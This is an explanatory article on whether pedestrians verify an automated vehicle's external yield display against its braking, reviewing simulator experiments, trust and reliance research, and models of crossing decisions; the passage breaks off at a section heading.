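# Do pedestrians check an automated vehicle's yield signal against its actual motion?

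## What are the two sources of information, and what would checking look like?

An external human-machine interface (eHMI) is a light, symbol, text or sound on the outside of a vehicle that informs people around it. Carmakers and researchers have developed eHMIs mainly for automated vehicles, which may have an inattentive driver or none at all. A pedestrian who is unsure whether an ordinary car will stop can look for eye contact or a wave from the driver. An automated vehicle may offer neither, and an eHMI is one proposed replacement. Google filed the first known patent for one in 2013. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 620 publications on eHMIs from 2014 to 2025 and found that pedestrians were by far the most studied road users.

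A pedestrian stands at a kerb with no traffic light to determine who goes first. A car approaches with no visible driver, and a strip of light on its front begins to pulse, signalling that the car is yielding (slowing or stopping to let the pedestrian cross first). The pedestrian can step out at once or wait a moment to see whether the car really slows. The choice matters if the signal is wrong, or if it is correct but meant for someone else, such as a second pedestrian further down the road.

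Some people already watch driverless cars this way. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist in San Francisco, would step onto a marked crosswalk, look at the approaching robotaxi and wait to see whether it would stop. He recorded more than a dozen cases in which the cars drove on.

### Motion cues and displays

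Motion cues are what the vehicle's speed, distance and braking show about its intention. Researchers call them implicit or kinematic cues, and call the display an explicit cue. According to Tran and colleagues, motion cues are pedestrians' main source of information in today's traffic. In early trials with cars that appeared to be driverless, researchers found that this is largely true of automated vehicles too.

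A light delivers its information as soon as it turns on, whereas braking slows the car gradually. *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulator experiment at the University of Leeds in which a virtual car approached at about 48 km/h and began braking at 2.99 metres per second squared when it was 33 metres away. After one second of braking, the car is still moving at about 37 km/h. A pedestrian who waits for the motion to become clear therefore loses some of the time the display could have saved.

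Time to arrival is the number of seconds until the vehicle reaches the crossing point if it keeps its current speed. For a car 38 metres away at 48 km/h, it is only about 2.8 seconds, roughly the time an adult needs to walk across one traffic lane.

Lights are the most common kind of display in the research, with 163 publications in the review by Tran and colleagues, followed closely by screens that show text or symbols, with 153. Designers have also tried animated eyes, sounds and images projected onto the road. The main kinds work as follows:

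- **Light bands.** The standard example is the slow pulsing light band, a strip of light, usually cyan, that brightens and dims slowly to signal yielding. Kaleefathullah and colleagues used a thick white version around the top edges and grille of the car, which pulsed between 30% and 100% of full brightness every 0.8 seconds. They had made it brighter after some people in pilot tests failed to notice it.
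- **Symbols.** Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, borrowed from American pedestrian signals. A green walking figure on the grille meant that the car would stop, and a yellow hand meant that it would not.
- **Text.** Words need no training but do need a shared language. Bellet and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, combined text with symbols. Their car showed a hand on an amber square while it braked, and a green pedestrian with the French for "Please Cross" only once it had stopped.
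- **Flashing headlights.** Drivers already use these to give way in some countries, so the signal is familiar, and any car can produce it.

Few of these designs have reached public roads. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, chose to signal yielding with moving grey and white rectangles on a roof display, as TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* described. Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lamps, but these show only that the car is driving itself. The Chinese operators Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai rely mainly on the vehicle's motion.

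A vehicle's signal can carry a state message, which reports what the vehicle is doing ("I am braking"), or an intent message, which reports what it will do for the pedestrian ("I intend to yield to you"). *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* (Habibovic, Lundgren and colleagues, 2018) describes a strip of light at the top of the windscreen that combined both. The middle of the strip lit up when the car was in automated mode, and the light spread towards the sides when the car was about to yield. A slow pulse meant that the car was waiting, and a shrinking light meant that it was about to drive off.

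A pedestrian can immediately check a signal that means "I am braking" against the car's motion. A signal that means "I'm about to yield" is a forecast, so there may briefly be nothing to check it against. The forecast can also change. In the design by Habibovic and colleagues, the car could cancel the signal if, for example, the pedestrian turned and walked away from the crossing.

### Four combinations of display and motion

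Checking means waiting for motion cues to confirm the display's message before stepping out. In most encounters, an observer can't tell whether a pedestrian has checked. If the light signals yielding and the car yields, a pedestrian who checks and one who looks only at the light will both cross. The table shows what each pedestrian would do in the four possible cases.

| | Vehicle yields | Vehicle does not yield |
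|---|---|---|
| **Display signals yielding** | Both people cross. Only the timing of the first step can separate them. | A person who checks stays on the kerb. A person who follows the display steps out. |
| **Display does not signal yielding** | A person who reads the motion crosses once the braking is clear. A person who depends on the display waits. | Both people should wait. The case shows how many step out anyway. |

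The top right-hand cell is the most revealing. Researchers create it with a failure trial, in which the display signals yielding but the vehicle does not slow down. Such trials have to be rare, or participants learn to ignore the display. Kaleefathullah and colleagues gave each participant 50 trials. The car yielded with the light on in 24, yielded without the light in 8, and drove past without the light in 16. The other 2 were failure trials. Participants had read in the consent form that the light meant the car was yielding, so they had no reason to doubt it before the first failure.

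The lower left-hand cell is also informative, although the mistake there delays pedestrians but doesn't endanger them. If the display is dark, the car's motion is the only evidence. If it shows a "wait" symbol while the car is stopping, the symbol contradicts the motion. In the experiment by Holländer and colleagues, every participant who met that combination stayed where they were.

Real traffic does not always fit the table. A car may brake for a queue ahead and not for the person at the kerb, who would then be wrong to infer that it is yielding to them. Even careful checking can establish only that the car is slowing, not why. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) studied this ambiguity in an experiment with 30 participants, reported in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for*.

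### What checking predicts

If pedestrians check the signal against the car's motion, the timing of their first steps should depend on when the car visibly brakes, not on when the light comes on. The usual measure is crossing initiation time, the time from when a gap opens in traffic to the pedestrian's first step into the road. Researchers can separate the effects of the light and the braking by changing when one starts relative to the other. In the Leeds experiment, the light came on one second before the car began to brake for one group of participants and one second after for the other. If participants checked perfectly, the two groups would step out at about the same moment.

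The group with the early light stepped out sooner. This is evidence that the light influenced them, but it does not prove that they ignored the car's motion. A light can also lead pedestrians to expect braking, which may help them recognise it faster. Steps taken before the car begins to brake are better evidence that pedestrians ignored its motion, because there is no braking to see yet.

If pedestrians check the light against the car's motion, a light without braking should also not raise the number of crossings. Testing this requires a baseline, because some people step out in front of a car that shows no light and does not slow. Kaleefathullah and colleagues excluded 7 of their 60 participants who had done so, or had already crossed, in more than 6 of 18 trials in which the car did not yield. The researchers judged that nobody would walk like that in real traffic. Among the remaining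 participants, stepping out in front of a non-yielding car was very rare until the first failure trial, when about a third did it.

Eye movements are another test, since a person who checks should look back at the vehicle's approach after seeing the light. They are harder to interpret than a footstep because the light is on the vehicle, so a person who glances at the bumper could be reading the signal or judging the speed.

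Self-reports are even weaker evidence. In *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026), a study of displays for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, 24 participants said they had relied mainly on the explicit signals, and 3 said they had relied only on cues such as the vehicle's motion. But someone who noticed the light, waited for the car to slow and then crossed might well name the light as the reason. In the experiment by Holländer and colleagues, 4 of the 18 participants did describe checking, saying they had waited longer to see if the car would really stop.

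### Trust, reliance and compliance

The terms for these mistakes come from human-factors research on autopilots, alarms and industrial control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it or to make biased decisions. They called the opposite error disuse, the neglect of automation that would have helped, and named false alarms as a common cause. Waiting at the kerb in front of a stationary car with an accurate yield signal is an example of disuse.

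Over-reliance on a vehicle's display means acting on the display when the vehicle's motion does not support it. Some papers call this misuse. Kaleefathullah and colleagues defined misuse as stepping into the road without critically evaluating the display's instructions, but an experiment can observe only the step, not whether the pedestrian evaluated the instructions.

Compliance is the tendency to do what an automated alert cues a person to do. People who cross when a light correctly signals that a car is yielding are complying, and this saves them time. Compliance becomes an error, which researchers call an error of commission, when a person follows the cue despite available information that contradicts it. In a failure trial, the car's motion provides that information because the car is not slowing down.

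*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and how reliable it is. People overtrust a system when their trust exceeds its capabilities and distrust it when their trust falls short of them. If a light is accurate in 95 out of 100 encounters, a pedestrian who expects it never to fail is overtrusting it, even if they never encounter a failure.

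Lee and See also asked how specific people's trust is to particular parts of a system. A pedestrian can trust the display but doubt the car, or the reverse. Holländer and colleagues had participants rate the two separately on a five-point scale after every trial. Trust in the display averaged 4.29 and confidence in the vehicle 3.79. These figures are rough, since there were only 18 participants, but they suggest that people can trust the display more than the vehicle.

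None of these ratings measures checking. Lee and See write that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". Whether trust leads to reliance also depends on intentions, time pressure, effort and habit. A pedestrian may trust a light completely but still wait for the car to slow out of habit, while another may distrust it but step out anyway because a bus is about to leave.

The data support treating trust and dependence separately. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation that measured both and found that the correlation across people was, on average, quite low. In pedestrian research, however, *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality* (2020) describes a virtual reality experiment from the previous year in which trust in automated vehicles correlated strongly with where pedestrians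 looked, how close they let the vehicle come and how long they spent jaywalking. Trust ratings can therefore provide some information about behaviour, but a high score does not show that anyone would have stepped in front of a moving car.

### How researchers study it

The cheapest method is to show people videos and ask what they would do. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI*, showed 40 students an approaching car on a 65-inch screen. The headlight animation varied, and the car either braked or kept a constant speed. The lights seemed to affect the answers more when the car kept its speed. Video lets researchers test many combinations of light and motion quickly, but it records a judgement or a keypress rather than actual crossing.

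With a virtual reality headset, participants can step into the road. Holländer and colleagues placed participants on a virtual pavement with a car 39 metres away travelling at 30 km/h, and logged when they entered the road and whether they hesitated. Headset studies can also count collisions, as Lee and colleagues did. Space is often tight. In Holländer and colleagues' experiment, people could walk only about three metres, and some worried about hitting the wall.

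In a walk-in projection simulator, images cover the surfaces of a room, and participants walk freely and can see their own bodies. The one at Leeds measures nine metres by four. It tracks a person's position throughout the trial, so it can record when someone steps out, notices that the car is not slowing and steps back, which a yes-or-no answer would miss.

Researchers can also use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden driver controls a real car that appears to drive itself. The car has the weight, noise and braking of a real vehicle, but researchers can't let it keep driving towards a participant who has stepped out, so the most informative case in the table is almost impossible to test. Studies with physical prototypes also tend to rely on ratings, and Tran and colleagues report that the results for displays are more mixed in these studies than in virtual reality, where the benefits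 are clear.

Most of this work was not designed to detect checking. Tran and colleagues found 88 publications on motion cues and 89 on message content, but only 14 on malfunctions, misleading signals or overtrust.

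## How well can pedestrians tell from motion alone that a vehicle is stopping?

A pedestrian who checks a display against the vehicle's motion has to judge that motion in time to act on it. People get plenty of practice at this, because drivers in ordinary traffic rarely give them any other signal.

### How people manage in ordinary traffic

In late 2017, observers at six crossing points in Leeds, Athens and Munich recorded 701 encounters in which a pedestrian and a vehicle reached the same stretch of road at about the same time. No driver sounded the horn and only two flashed their headlights, according to *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021). About 4% of drivers made a hand gesture, ranging from 2% at the Leeds junction to 10% at the Munich one. About 6% of pedestrians gestured, and 89% looked towards the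 approaching vehicle.

Drivers changed speed far more often than they gestured. Of 200 vehicles at the Leeds junction, 59 slowed for the pedestrian and 13 stopped, while 116 slowed for other traffic. In *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, Dey and Terken (2017) coded video of busy traffic and likewise found that vehicle movement mattered more than explicit communication, which they described as "rare to non-existent".

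Eye contact is harder to study. The observers in the three cities planned to record it, but dropped the category after pilot sessions because they couldn't be sure when it happened. They also questioned 144 of the pedestrians just after they crossed, and 27% reported mutual eye contact with the driver. About half of those in Leeds and Athens said they used no information from the driver. In Munich the figure was about 20%, but only 14 people answered there.

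Some of the reported eye contact may not have happened. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019) ran two online experiments with 180 people each, using photographs of a car 5 to 30 metres away in nine kinds of light. Before seeing the photographs, 79% of participants believed that pedestrians can see through a windscreen and make eye contact. Participants said they could not tell where the driver was looking in 91% of responses at 15 metres and 60% at 5 metres. By the end, only 53% still believed that pedestrians can make eye contact through a windscreen. A photograph on a home computer probably shows less than a person would see at the roadside, so the exact distances are uncertain. But at city speeds, a pedestrian often has to decide whether to cross when the car is much more than 15 metres away.

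Other researchers give eye contact a larger role. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018), a review, calls it particularly important and cites evidence that drivers who make eye contact are more likely to yield. In a 2015 field experiment by Guéguen and colleagues, which AlAdawy and colleagues summarise, more drivers stopped when a pedestrian looked them in the eye than when the pedestrian looked above their heads. These findings concern how a pedestrian's gaze affects the driver, so they are compatible with pedestrians learning little from the driver's face.

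Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2017), in *Agreeing To Cross*, analysed dashboard-camera clips containing 654 samples of pedestrian behaviour, most of them filmed in the Ukrainian city of Kremenchuk. Where there was no traffic signal, pedestrians looked at the approaching car before crossing in more than 90% of cases. The researchers counted this as communication, but pedestrians would also look at the car to judge its speed. They recorded only 13 hand gestures and 11 nods, usually in reply to something the driver had done. Nobody crossed without looking when the car was less than two seconds away.

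The observations in Leeds, Athens and Munich were made on roads with a speed limit of about 50 km/h. Lee and colleagues note that gestures may be more common where traffic is slower, or where a driver and a pedestrian are each waiting for the other to go. A driver's wave is probably most useful when both are waiting, because the pedestrian has no vehicle motion to judge by.

### Why braking is hard to see

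As a car approaches, its image on the pedestrian's retina grows, slowly at first and then very quickly. This growth, called optical expansion or looming, depends on both the car's distance and its speed. The image of a car that is 1.8 metres wide, 43 metres away and travelling at 13.4 metres per second (48 km/h) spans about 2.4 degrees and grows by about 0.75 degrees per second. Dividing the image's size by its rate of growth gives the car's time to arrival, 3.2 seconds. In principle, a person could therefore sense how soon a car will arrive without knowing its distance or speed.

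Perception researchers call this ratio tau. If a car keeps a constant speed, tau falls by one second every second, so its rate of change is −1. Braking makes it fall more slowly. Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023), in *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions*, give the formula:

rate of change of tau = (distance × deceleration ÷ speed²) − 1

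If the result is −0.5 or higher, the car is braking hard enough to stop before it reaches the observer. Researchers disagree about whether people use tau, and Tian and colleagues caution that their experiment can't settle the question.

Noticing that a car is braking is harder than seeing that it is coming, because the pedestrian has to detect a change in how fast the car's image is growing. *Learning to interpret novel eHMI* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2022) cites four studies from 1988 to 2008 as evidence that people often misjudge changes in speed, especially when the vehicle is far away.

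To see the size of the problem, suppose the car in the example starts braking 43 metres from the pedestrian and stops 3 metres short. It stops over 40 metres, so its deceleration is 13.4² ÷ (2 × 40), or about 2.24 metres per second squared. Kaleefathullah and colleagues used this rate for the gentler of the two braking patterns in their simulator. The table shows the car's approach second by second, assuming for simplicity that the pedestrian is standing straight ahead of it.

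| Seconds after braking starts | Speed (km/h) | Distance from pedestrian (m) | Distance if the car had not braked (m) | Time to arrival at current speed (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 40 | 30.7 | 29.6 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 32 | 20.7 | 16.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 24 | 12.9 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 7.4 | already past | 1.7 |
| 5 | 8 | 4.1 | already past | 1.9 |

After one second of braking, the car has lost about 17% of its speed, but it is only about 1.1 metres behind where it would have been without braking. Its image is about 4% smaller than it would have been at constant speed. The image is still growing faster than when braking started, at 1.2 degrees per second, up from 0.75, so the pedestrian has to notice that it is growing more slowly than it would if the car had kept its speed.

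Time to arrival is misleading for longer. It keeps falling until 4.3 seconds after braking starts, when the car is 6 metres away and moving at about 13 km/h. Until then, a pedestrian who relies on time to arrival alone will see the gap getting worse for crossing, although the car is going to stop.

The rate of change of tau is more informative. It jumps from −1 to −0.46 as soon as the car brakes, so there is evidence almost from the start that the car will stop. But it then rises to only −0.35 after three seconds and reaches +0.92 after five, so the evidence becomes hard to miss only when the car has nearly stopped.

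### Judging a car and deciding to cross

People might cross because they have worked out that a car is yielding, or because the gap looks big enough. Tian and colleagues separated these explanations by testing the same 30 people on two tasks in the walk-in simulator at Leeds. In one task, participants could cross a single lane in front of a driverless car. In the other, they watched part of a car's approach from the kerb and said whether it was stopping for them or keeping its speed.

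The car started at 25, 40 or 55 km/h, with a time to arrival of 3 or 6 seconds. It braked at once, braked after a delay or kept a constant speed. When it braked, it stopped 2.5 metres from the participant. Each participant met each of the 18 combinations twice in the crossing task, for a total of 1,080 trials. For the judgement task, the researchers cut each approach into four clips, which produced 2,160 answers.

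When a car kept its speed, almost nobody crossed in front of it with 3 seconds to arrival, but more than half did with 6 seconds. The next table shows the number of early crossings in the 6-second trials, meaning those that began before the car's braking could have been more than a subtle cue. Each cell is out of 60 trials.

| Starting speed | Car keeps its speed | Car brakes at once | Car brakes after a delay |
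|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 32 | 31 | 31 |
| 40 km/h | 36 | 43 | 33 |
| 55 km/h | 37 | 44 | 44 |

The differences between the three kinds of driving were not statistically significant. People who crossed early seem to have accepted the gap whether or not the car was going to yield. They were also more likely to cross when the car was faster, but a faster car with the same time to arrival starts further away. The car began 92 metres from the participant at 55 km/h and 42 metres away at 25 km/h.

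Participants were more likely to say that a slow car was stopping, even when it wasn't, which is the opposite of the pattern for early crossings. When the car held a steady 25 km/h, nearly 90% at first thought it was giving way at 6 seconds away, and 65% did at 3 seconds away. If early crossings had depended on these judgements, people should have crossed more often in front of the slow cars.

Because of the bias towards seeing slow cars as yielding, some correct answers also don't show that participants detected braking. In the delayed-braking trials where the car started at 25 km/h and 6 seconds from arrival, about 94% of participants said after the first clip that the car was stopping. The car did stop later, but it had not begun to brake when the clip ended.

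Judgements and crossings agreed much better once the car was close. People recognised yielding more readily when the car braked from the start, and more of them then crossed before it had fully stopped. When it braked late, they tended to wait for a complete stop. Braking strength cannot explain the advantage of early braking, because the late braking was two to three times as hard, but early braking did give people more time to watch the car slow down.

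This was a small experiment with one car in one lane, and people answering questions from the kerb may judge differently from people about to walk. Still, the results suggest that a pedestrian who steps out early in front of a car with a lit display may be neither following the display nor checking it against the car's motion, but crossing because the gap is acceptable anyway. A pedestrian who tries to check the display may also take a low speed as confirmation that the car is yielding.

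### Go early or wait

Some people crossed soon after a yielding car appeared, and others waited until it had stopped or was about to stop. Few crossed in between. Tian and colleagues explain this pattern by a change of strategy. People judge the gap while the car is far away. As the car approaches, the gap shrinks but the braking is not yet convincing, so people hesitate until the car has clearly yielded.

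The size of each peak depends on the initial gap. In the 3-second trials of the Leeds experiment, the early peak almost disappeared. *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants pressed a button to cross. In only 118 of 3,000 trials, they pressed it when the vehicle had just appeared and was still far away. When the vehicle yielded, more than 90% of participants started to cross when it had stopped or nearly stopped. The vehicle was then 7.3 metres away on average, and it stopped 4 metres away.

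Researchers have tried to reproduce the pattern with evidence-accumulation models, which psychologists first developed for simple laboratory choices. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, reviewed 28 publications that apply such models to traffic. The basic equation is:

dD = v dt + σ dW

D is the evidence a person has gathered so far. The drift, v, is the average rate at which new evidence arrives, and σ dW is random noise. The person acts when D reaches a boundary. A high boundary represents caution, because reaching it takes more evidence and usually more time. Because of the noise, the same person may act at different moments in identical situations.

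The drift is often constant in laboratory tasks, but for a pedestrian it has to change as the car moves. In *At the Zebra Crossing*, Giles, Markkula and colleagues (2019) made it depend on the car's time to arrival and on how fast that time was changing. A large gap gives strong evidence for crossing, so some simulated pedestrians reach the boundary at once. As the car gets closer, the evidence weakens and those still at the kerb wait. When the car has slowed enough, the evidence becomes strong again and the rest cross. A single process can therefore produce both the early and late peaks in crossing times. According to Bontje and colleagues, this model reproduced crossing times nearly as well as a more complicated one with two separate stages.

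*Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions* (Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues, 2022) later added the car's distance as a cue and represented a display as a fixed boost to the evidence. In such a model, the display reduces how much evidence the car's motion has to supply but doesn't replace it. A 2023 model by Markkula and colleagues simulated both the driver and the pedestrian. Bontje and colleagues report that it produced two peaks only when it included both evidence accumulation and a pedestrian who combines noisy perception with prior expectations.

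These models fit the timing of crossings, but the case that pedestrians actually accumulate evidence is weaker than the number of publications suggests. Seven of the 28 publications compared accumulation with a simpler rule, in which a person acts as soon as a cue passes a fixed threshold. Five favoured accumulation and one found a partial improvement, but all six studied drivers braking or steering. The only one about pedestrians, by Tian and colleagues in 2025, favoured the threshold, though the comparison was not quite fair because the researchers reused an older accumulation model without refitting it to their data. The research community is also small, with 23 of the 28 publications sharing an author with the review.

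Another difficulty is that most of the models use one set of parameters for all participants. If half of a group always went early and half always waited, the combined data would have two peaks even though no individual switched strategies. Whether individuals switch matters for displays, because a light might affect habitual waiters but not people who go early.

Other kinds of model can produce similar behaviour. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) treats pedestrians as making the best choices they can with noisy vision. Its model is meant to reproduce how a higher speed encourages early crossings but discourages crossing in front of a car that is already yielding. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reproduces another pattern in the human data, that people cross sooner when a car begins braking earlier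 and stops further away. It also simulates people who step out, change their minds and retreat. In all these explanations, motion gives weak evidence of yielding at first and strong evidence later.

### The cost of waiting

In the calculation for the 48 km/h car, a pedestrian who waits until the car is about 7.3 metres away, the average in the button-press experiment, waits roughly four seconds after braking starts. Someone convinced by the first second of braking waits only that second, but has to decide from a 1.1-metre difference in position. A more cautious pedestrian waits longer, and so does the car's passenger.

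A display that lights up when braking starts can save pedestrians little time if the gap is so large that they would have crossed anyway, or if the car has already stopped. It could save the most time between these two situations, when the gap looks too small and the braking is still hard to see. But a pedestrian who acts on the light then has only weak evidence from the car's motion to check it against.

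## When does a truthful display change the decision to cross?

A display that signals yielding only when the car really is braking can still change when people decide to cross.

### Light band against flashing headlights

The most detailed test is *Learning to interpret novel eHMI*, a 2022 experiment by Lee and colleagues. Forty people aged 19 to 34 took part in the walk-in simulator at Leeds. Half saw cars with a slow pulsing light band around the windscreen, and half saw cars with flashing headlights. Two cars approached along a single lane at 40, 48 or 56 km/h (25, 30 or 35 mph), with the second 2, 3, 4 or 5 seconds behind the first. Participants were asked to cross between them if they felt comfortable doing so.

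Each person completed 144 trials in three blocks. The second car kept its speed in half of the trials, and in the rest it began to brake 38.5 metres from the pedestrian and stopped 2.5 metres short. Half of the braking cars turned on their signal as braking began, and no car signalled without braking. Nobody told the participants what the signals meant.

On average, people stepped out about 1.1 seconds earlier with the headlights than in front of a braking car that gave no signal, but only about 0.2 seconds earlier with the light band. The headlights' effect was statistically reliable in six of the twelve combinations of speed and gap, mostly those with lower speeds and shorter gaps. The light band's effect was reliable in one.

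The second car's signal always came on when the car was 38.5 metres away, so its timing relative to the gap varied with speed and gap length. The results therefore don't establish that pedestrians have no use for a display when the gap is long or the car is fast. With a 2-second gap at 40 km/h, the second car had been braking and signalling for about 1.4 seconds when the first car cleared the crossing point and the gap opened. With a 5-second gap at 56 km/h, the signal came on about 2.5 seconds after the gap opened. The table lists the combinations in order of this timing, calculated from the speeds and distances. The savings are averages over the three blocks, and the reliable ones are in bold.

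| Speed and gap | Signal comes on, relative to the gap opening (s) | Time saved by headlights (s) | Time saved by light band (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h, 2 s | 1.4 before | **2.2** | 0.6 |
| 48 km/h, 2 s | 0.9 before | **2.0** | **0.9** |
| 56 km/h, 2 s | 0.5 before | **1.6** | 0.3 |
| 40 km/h, 3 s | 0.4 before | **1.7** | 0.3 |
| 48 km/h, 3 s | 0.1 after | **1.5** | 0.0 |
| 56 km/h, 3 s | 0.5 after | 0.8 | 0.2 |
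| 40 km/h, 4 s | 0.6 after | **1.5** | −0.1 |
| 48 km/h, 4 s | 1.1 after | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 56 km/h, 4 s | 1.5 after | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 40 km/h, 5 s | 1.6 after | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 48 km/h, 5 s | 2.1 after | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 56 km/h, 5 s | 2.5 after | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The headlights saved the most time when they were already on as the gap opened, and little when they came on more than a second later, by which time many people had started crossing. Even when the second car never braked, about 40% of participants crossed while it was more than 42.5 metres away, too far for any signal to have come on. The weak results at long gaps may therefore partly reflect a signal that came too late to affect the decision. A light that came on at 70 metres might have changed some of those decisions too.

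Lee and colleagues also concluded that familiarity matters. The headlights saved about 1.4 seconds in the first block. The light band saved almost nothing in that block, which contained 12 trials with the light on, and about a quarter of a second in each later block. The headlights' advantage shrank to about 0.9 seconds after the first block, mainly because people became quicker to cross in front of braking cars that gave no signal. They seem to have learned how these cars moved.

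The headlights were also easier to see. In a fourth block, participants pressed a button as soon as they noticed the signal. They noticed the headlights when the car was 31.3 metres away and the light band when it was 27.8 metres away. A car braking from 48 km/h covers the difference in about 0.3 seconds, so visibility probably explains only part of the headlights' advantage. The groups also differed slightly without a signal. The headlight group waited about 0.3 seconds longer on average, so a signal could shorten its wait by more.

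Familiarity is a plausible explanation for the rest. British drivers commonly flash their headlights to give way, although under the Highway Code they should flash only to show that they are there. But the experiment did not vary familiarity separately from brightness or flashing rate. In a later Leeds study, *Crossing in the dark*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2026) told participants beforehand what the light band meant, and the band shortened crossing initiation time for both younger and older adults.

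### How the car brakes

In the headlight experiment, the braking rate depended only on the starting speed. Dey, Matviienko and colleagues (2021) instead paired a display with different driving styles in *Communicating the intention of an automated vehicle to pedestrians*. According to Lee and colleagues, the study used a test track and a hidden driver, and participants moved a slider to show how willing they were to cross. The display affected their willingness when the car braked gently or early, but not when it braked aggressively or kept a constant speed.

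Dey and colleagues concluded that a display is most convincing when the car is slow enough not to be an obvious threat but still fast enough to make people doubt that it will stop. When the display and the motion conflicted, people relied on the motion. A display may have little effect when the car brakes aggressively, because the car stays fast for longer and then slows unmistakably.

A newer experiment at Hunan University produced partly conflicting results. Tian, Luo and Tan (2025), in *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence*, showed six videos to 23 people aged 22 to 29. In each, a car was travelling at 50 km/h when it was 50 metres away, and it stopped where the viewer was standing. It braked mildly throughout, aggressively throughout, or mildly and then aggressively. In half the videos, a screen on the front of the car showed the Chinese for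 "Please Cross" in green. Viewers swiped up or down on a tablet as their willingness to cross changed.

From seven to four seconds before the car stopped, viewers were about equally willing to cross with and without the text. They were more willing with the text from three seconds before the stop if the car braked mildly or in the mixed style, and from two seconds before if it braked aggressively. The text also reduced anxiety and perceived risk for all three braking styles, and made the differences between the styles smaller.

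The display therefore had an effect during aggressive braking, unlike in the experiment by Dey and colleagues. The method may explain the difference, because watching a video carries no risk, and text that tells people to cross might raise their reported willingness without making them more likely to step out. The sample of 23 young adults is also too limited to establish under which braking style the display has the largest effect.

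According to Tian, Luo and Tan, the text helped slightly more during mixed braking than during aggressive braking. In interviews, participants said that the early slowing in the mixed style seemed to show that the car was yielding, but that it then stayed fast enough to make them doubt it. The display was useful during mixed braking because the motion cues were inconsistent, even though the car did stop.

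### Roads with and without a zebra crossing

Pedestrians can also use road markings to judge who should go first. Madigan, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian interactions with Automated Vehicles*, simulated a crossroads with two one-way lanes. Each of their 38 participants, aged 22 to 58, completed 52 trials, half with a zebra crossing. The car approached at 40 km/h and always stopped at the junction line, 8 to 10 metres from the pedestrian. A yielding car then edged forward at 2.4 or 4.8 km/h for four seconds, stopped again and waited, while a non-yielding car accelerated past the pedestrian.

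In half of the yielding trials, a slow pulsing light band came on as the car began to edge forward. As in the headlight experiment, the researchers did not explain the light. People crossed before the car in 77% of yielding trials and 26% of non-yielding ones, so they used its motion.

In the yielding trials, people started to cross after 6.1 seconds on average with the zebra crossing and 8.9 seconds without it. The light shortened the average from 7.8 to 7.2 seconds. The light made a significant difference only where there was no zebra crossing, where it led more people to cross while the car was edging forward. The average may exaggerate how much time most people saved, because participants could also let the car pass and cross behind it several seconds later. A few people who crossed ahead of the car because of the light could therefore account for much of the 0.6-second difference.

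Madigan and colleagues think the zebra crossing mattered more than the light because participants expected the car to obey the priority rule. The timing of the light may also have contributed. In the non-yielding trials, 33% of participants' crossings with the zebra began while the car was still braking for the junction line, compared with 11% without it. The yielding cars approached the line in the same way, so many people at the zebra had probably started to cross before the light could come on.

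### Do displays matter mainly between the two peaks?

Many researchers expect displays to help mainly between the early and late peaks in crossing times, when the car's intention is still unclear. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, tested only yielding cars for this reason. Their 40 participants trusted the cars more and felt safer when the cars had a light band, but an experiment with only yielding cars can't show that displays matter less at other times.

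If the claim is right, a display should move some crossings from the late peak into the period between the peaks and leave the early peak unchanged. With the headlights in the 2022 experiment, some people did begin crossing between the peaks, when the car was about 32 metres away, soon after the headlights became noticeable, and the two peaks became less distinct. With the light band, the two peaks were almost the same as with no signal.

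The experiment could not test whether a display would also change the early peak, because those crossings began when the second car was more than 42.5 metres away, before either signal came on. Testing this would require a display that starts much earlier, perhaps before the car brakes.

*External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) reports a similar problem in an experiment with a display that came on at a fixed distance. The display shortened interactions by 12.8% on average, but it did not significantly reduce the differences between individuals and sometimes hindered the interaction. This may be because some people have already decided by the time the display comes on, while others are still waiting for information.

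Displays also seem to help later than the claim suggests. One second after the car in the Hunan videos had stopped, viewers were still more willing to cross with the text than without it. Tian, Luo and Tan suggest that people need time to be sure that a stopped car will not move off again. The edging car in the experiment by Madigan and colleagues created a similar doubt. It had already stopped once and was moving at walking pace or slower, so the pedestrian's problem was knowing whether it would let them go first, not detecting that it was slowing.

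The evidence therefore supports the broader claim that a truthful display has its largest effect when the pedestrian has not yet decided and the car's motion doesn't make clear whether it will yield. This often happens between the two peaks, but it can also happen when the car is stationary or barely moving.

### What people say and what they do

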